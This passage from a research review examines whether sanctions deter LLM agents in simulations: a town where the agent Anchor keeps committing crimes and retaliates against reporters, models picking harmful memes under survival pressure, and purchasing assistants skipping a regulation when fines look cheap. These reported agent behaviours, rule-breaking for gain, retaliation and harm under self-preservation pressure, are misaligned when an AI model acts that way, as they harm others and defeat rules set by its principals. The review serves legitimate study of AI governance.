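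Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in the town. In one set of runs, proof depended on witnesses, and the researchers set each report's chance of success to match real rates of legal action in New South Wales. A report of intimidation, for example, succeeded 49 percent of the time. In the other set, the town kept a signed record of every action, so the victim of a real crime could always prove it. The sanction for a proven crime was a loss of Influence, a score that affected how much an agent earned from work.

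Each set had five runs of two simulated days, with these combined results:

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports, each leading to a sanction | 21 | 36 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 | 31 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |

After a sanction, the median time before the agent offended again was one game hour, typically its next turn, since each agent took one turn per hour. No further crime followed eight of the sanctions, but seven of those came just before a run ended.

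One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86 percent of the crimes. Its profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict. This makes the test severe but narrow. The researchers had in effect instructed Anchor to offend, and sanctions did not override that instruction.

The sanctions were also too weak to deter an agent that cared only about Influence. An offender gained 80 points from an intimidation, the most common crime, and lost 210 if a report was proven. But only about a third of crimes led to a report, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate an expected loss of about 69 points when proof was certain and 34 when it depended on witnesses. By the test used for the speeding taxi, the gain g was greater than the expected penalty p × S in both cases. The agents kept offending, but the experiment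 doesn't show whether a heavier sanction would have stopped them.

Some evidence suggests that Anchor was not weighing the gains from crime against the penalties. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers also ran the town with the effects of Influence switched off, so crime no longer brought that gain. Crime was lower than in the matching run in three of six pairs and higher in the other three. If removing the reward for crime made no clear difference, raising the penalty might not have made much either.

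### What happened to the other agents

Crime was lower in four of the five pairs of runs when reports could rely on the record. Crimes by agents other than Anchor fell from 28 to 11. These agents received only three sanctions in total, so their own punishment can hardly explain the difference. They may have learned from what happened to Anchor.

The agents may equally have responded to their instructions. In the runs with the signed record, every agent read in its prompt that a reported crime "is always proven", while in the other runs it read only that a crime "may be proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. They suggest testing this by combining the signed record with the weaker wording, or witness proof with the stronger wording, though the second would mean lying to the agents.

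The earlier version of the experiment had a similar pattern. Agents could report crimes only at the police station, so they rarely did. Total crime rose from 191 crimes without enforcement to 267 and 260 under the two kinds of enforcement. But the agents other than Anchor committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the record. Enforcement may therefore have restrained the agents least inclined to offend, but not Anchor, the worst offender.

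This evidence is thin, because runs under identical rules varied widely and the researchers used no significance tests. All the agents ran on one model, which the researchers chose as a worst case. Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol in the experiment, and all three designed the system of rules built on it. They tried to limit the effect of this conflict of interest by registering their hypotheses in advance, reporting every run and publishing their code and data.

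Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A city that relies on one taxi company to report another would need to consider whether the reported company can retaliate.

Another simulation found that punishment did little to reform the agents that received it. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for points, and the prompt warned that the platform might remove harmful ones. Models still chose harmful memes at a high rate in the rounds after a removal, and Sakib and colleagues conclude that moderation did not deter them. This comparison is weak because a model that often picks harmful memes will also have more of them removed, so harmful choices would be common after removals even if each removal had a small deterrent effect. A better test would remove harmful memes at random and compare the same model's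 next choices after a removal and after a harmful meme was left up.

A different threat clearly made these models behave worse. When told in the prompt that they had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. They did so from the first round, before they had lost anything.

### When sanctions fall on compliant agents

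Sanctions in NormGym are always correct, and every proven report in the town results was also correct. Real institutions make mistakes, particularly when they rely on agents to report one another. Ye and Steinhardt examined this problem in three simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. In each simulation, half of the agents were broadly compliant and half were not. Any agent could report another, and the sanction was removal from the simulation.

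In the simplest system, one report was enough to remove an agent. When the non-compliant agents were models with flawed training in unrelated subjects, this system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as non-compliant ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations. It worked better in the fishing simulation, where reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. Another system also tracked how reliable each agent's past reports had been. Reports from an agent with a poor record counted for less, and each inaccurate report damaged the record more than the last. The table shows each system's score for removing non-compliant agents while sparing compliant ones, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

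| Simulation | Remove after any report | Check reports first | Also weigh the reporter's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.76 |
| Chatbots | 1.10 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| Fishing | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.47 |

In the main illustration, weighing the record halved the share of compliant agents removed while removing the same share of non-compliant ones. Across 12 combinations of simulation and type of non-compliant agent, this method came first or second in 11, though no system was best in all 12. Another language model decided which agents had actually broken the norms, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 percent of agents.

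Removal stops an agent from offending again without changing how it would behave if it returned. Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents their systems removed, but did not test whether the remaining agents behaved better after seeing a removal. Accurate sanctions matter for that too, because a newcomer that has to infer the norm from sanctions, as in NormGym, will probably infer the wrong norm if half of them fall on agents that did nothing wrong.

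*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with language-model agents in a public goods game, in which players decide how many tokens to contribute to a common pot. People contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round when they could pay to punish one another. The agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when they could punish one another, depending on the model's size. This may be partly because they tended to punish those who contributed more, which gives players no reason to be generous. The punishment rules differed for people and agents, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

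### Ignorance and indifference

Li and colleagues found that models could change their behaviour after being sanctioned, but learned less from sanctions on others. In the town study, the main offender ignored the sanctions it received, and any benefit appeared among the other agents. The two studies used sanctions for different purposes, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict.

A sanction in NormGym mainly gives the newcomer information it needs. The newcomer doesn't know the norm, gains nothing by breaking it and loses points if it does, so a red cross helps it much as a ticket might alert a taxi to a 30 km/h sign hidden behind a branch. Anchor already knew that intimidation was a crime, so a sanction could work only as a deterrent. But Anchor was more like the taxi whose rich owner has set it to speed, because its instructions gave it no reason to avoid the penalty.

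These cases call for different remedies. If an agent does not know a norm, the institution should first try stating it, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with a plain statement of the norm than with 200 steps of watching and making mistakes. Telling Anchor the rules again would presumably have achieved nothing. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterrence may depend more on what an agent "is told it wants" than on what happens to it. If so, someone has to change the agent's instructions or remove its ability to break the rules.

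Other differences between the studies complicate the comparison. NormGym punishes every violation immediately, whereas sanctions in the town followed only 14 percent of crimes when proof came from witnesses and 31 percent when it came from the record. The studies also used different models. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a NormGym newcomer a profile that rewards conflict, or by adding a crime to the town that no agent knows is forbidden. If the same model ignored sanctions in the first case and learned from them in the second, its motives would be the likely reason.

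### Fines for the company

In both studies, sanctions fall on the agent and never on its owner. The newcomer in NormGym loses points, and offenders in the town lose Influence. MAC-Bench, the benchmark of workplace rule-breaking, includes no sanctions.

The closest evidence comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), in which 12 models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier cost 5,200 dollars, while an uncertified one cost 2,800. In some versions, the prompt mentioned a fine that the company would have to pay.

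When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time. Adding a fine of 2,400 dollars and a statement that an audit was unlikely reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance to 34 percent and Gemma 4's to 48 percent, but five other models still complied every time. With a likely audit and a fine of 7,200 dollars, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time.

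Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late. Gemini 3 Flash's choices also fit the cost test, because the saving was 2,400 dollars and a fine of the same amount costs less than that on average when an audit is unlikely. However, the experiment always paired the small fine with news of weak enforcement, so it cannot separate the effect of naming a price from the effect of learning that the company would probably escape the fine.

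Some models complied far more often when told that another company had been fined. Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 percent of cases when the prompt mentioned only the regulation and a small fine, and in 92 percent when the prompt added that another company had received a fine. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12 to 80 percent. The same kind of evidence had less effect in NormGym, possibly because a newcomer there had to notice a red cross and work out what it was for, whereas these prompts stated the punishment explicitly.

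The fines in this experiment were announced but never imposed, and each percentage rests on at most 25 trials. More importantly, the company would have kept the saving as well as paid the fine. A model acting to save the company money would have had to compare the two, so its choice does not show how it would weigh its owner's loss against a goal of its own. The weight w in the extended cost test therefore remains unmeasured.

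A direct test would keep the task, the rule and the fine the same and vary only whether the agent, its owner or a stranger pays. If the agent's own score depended on finishing the task, the difference in compliance between these conditions would give an estimate of w. A longer version could also let the owner respond, for example by rewriting a profile like Anchor's after paying the fines for the agent's first few crimes.
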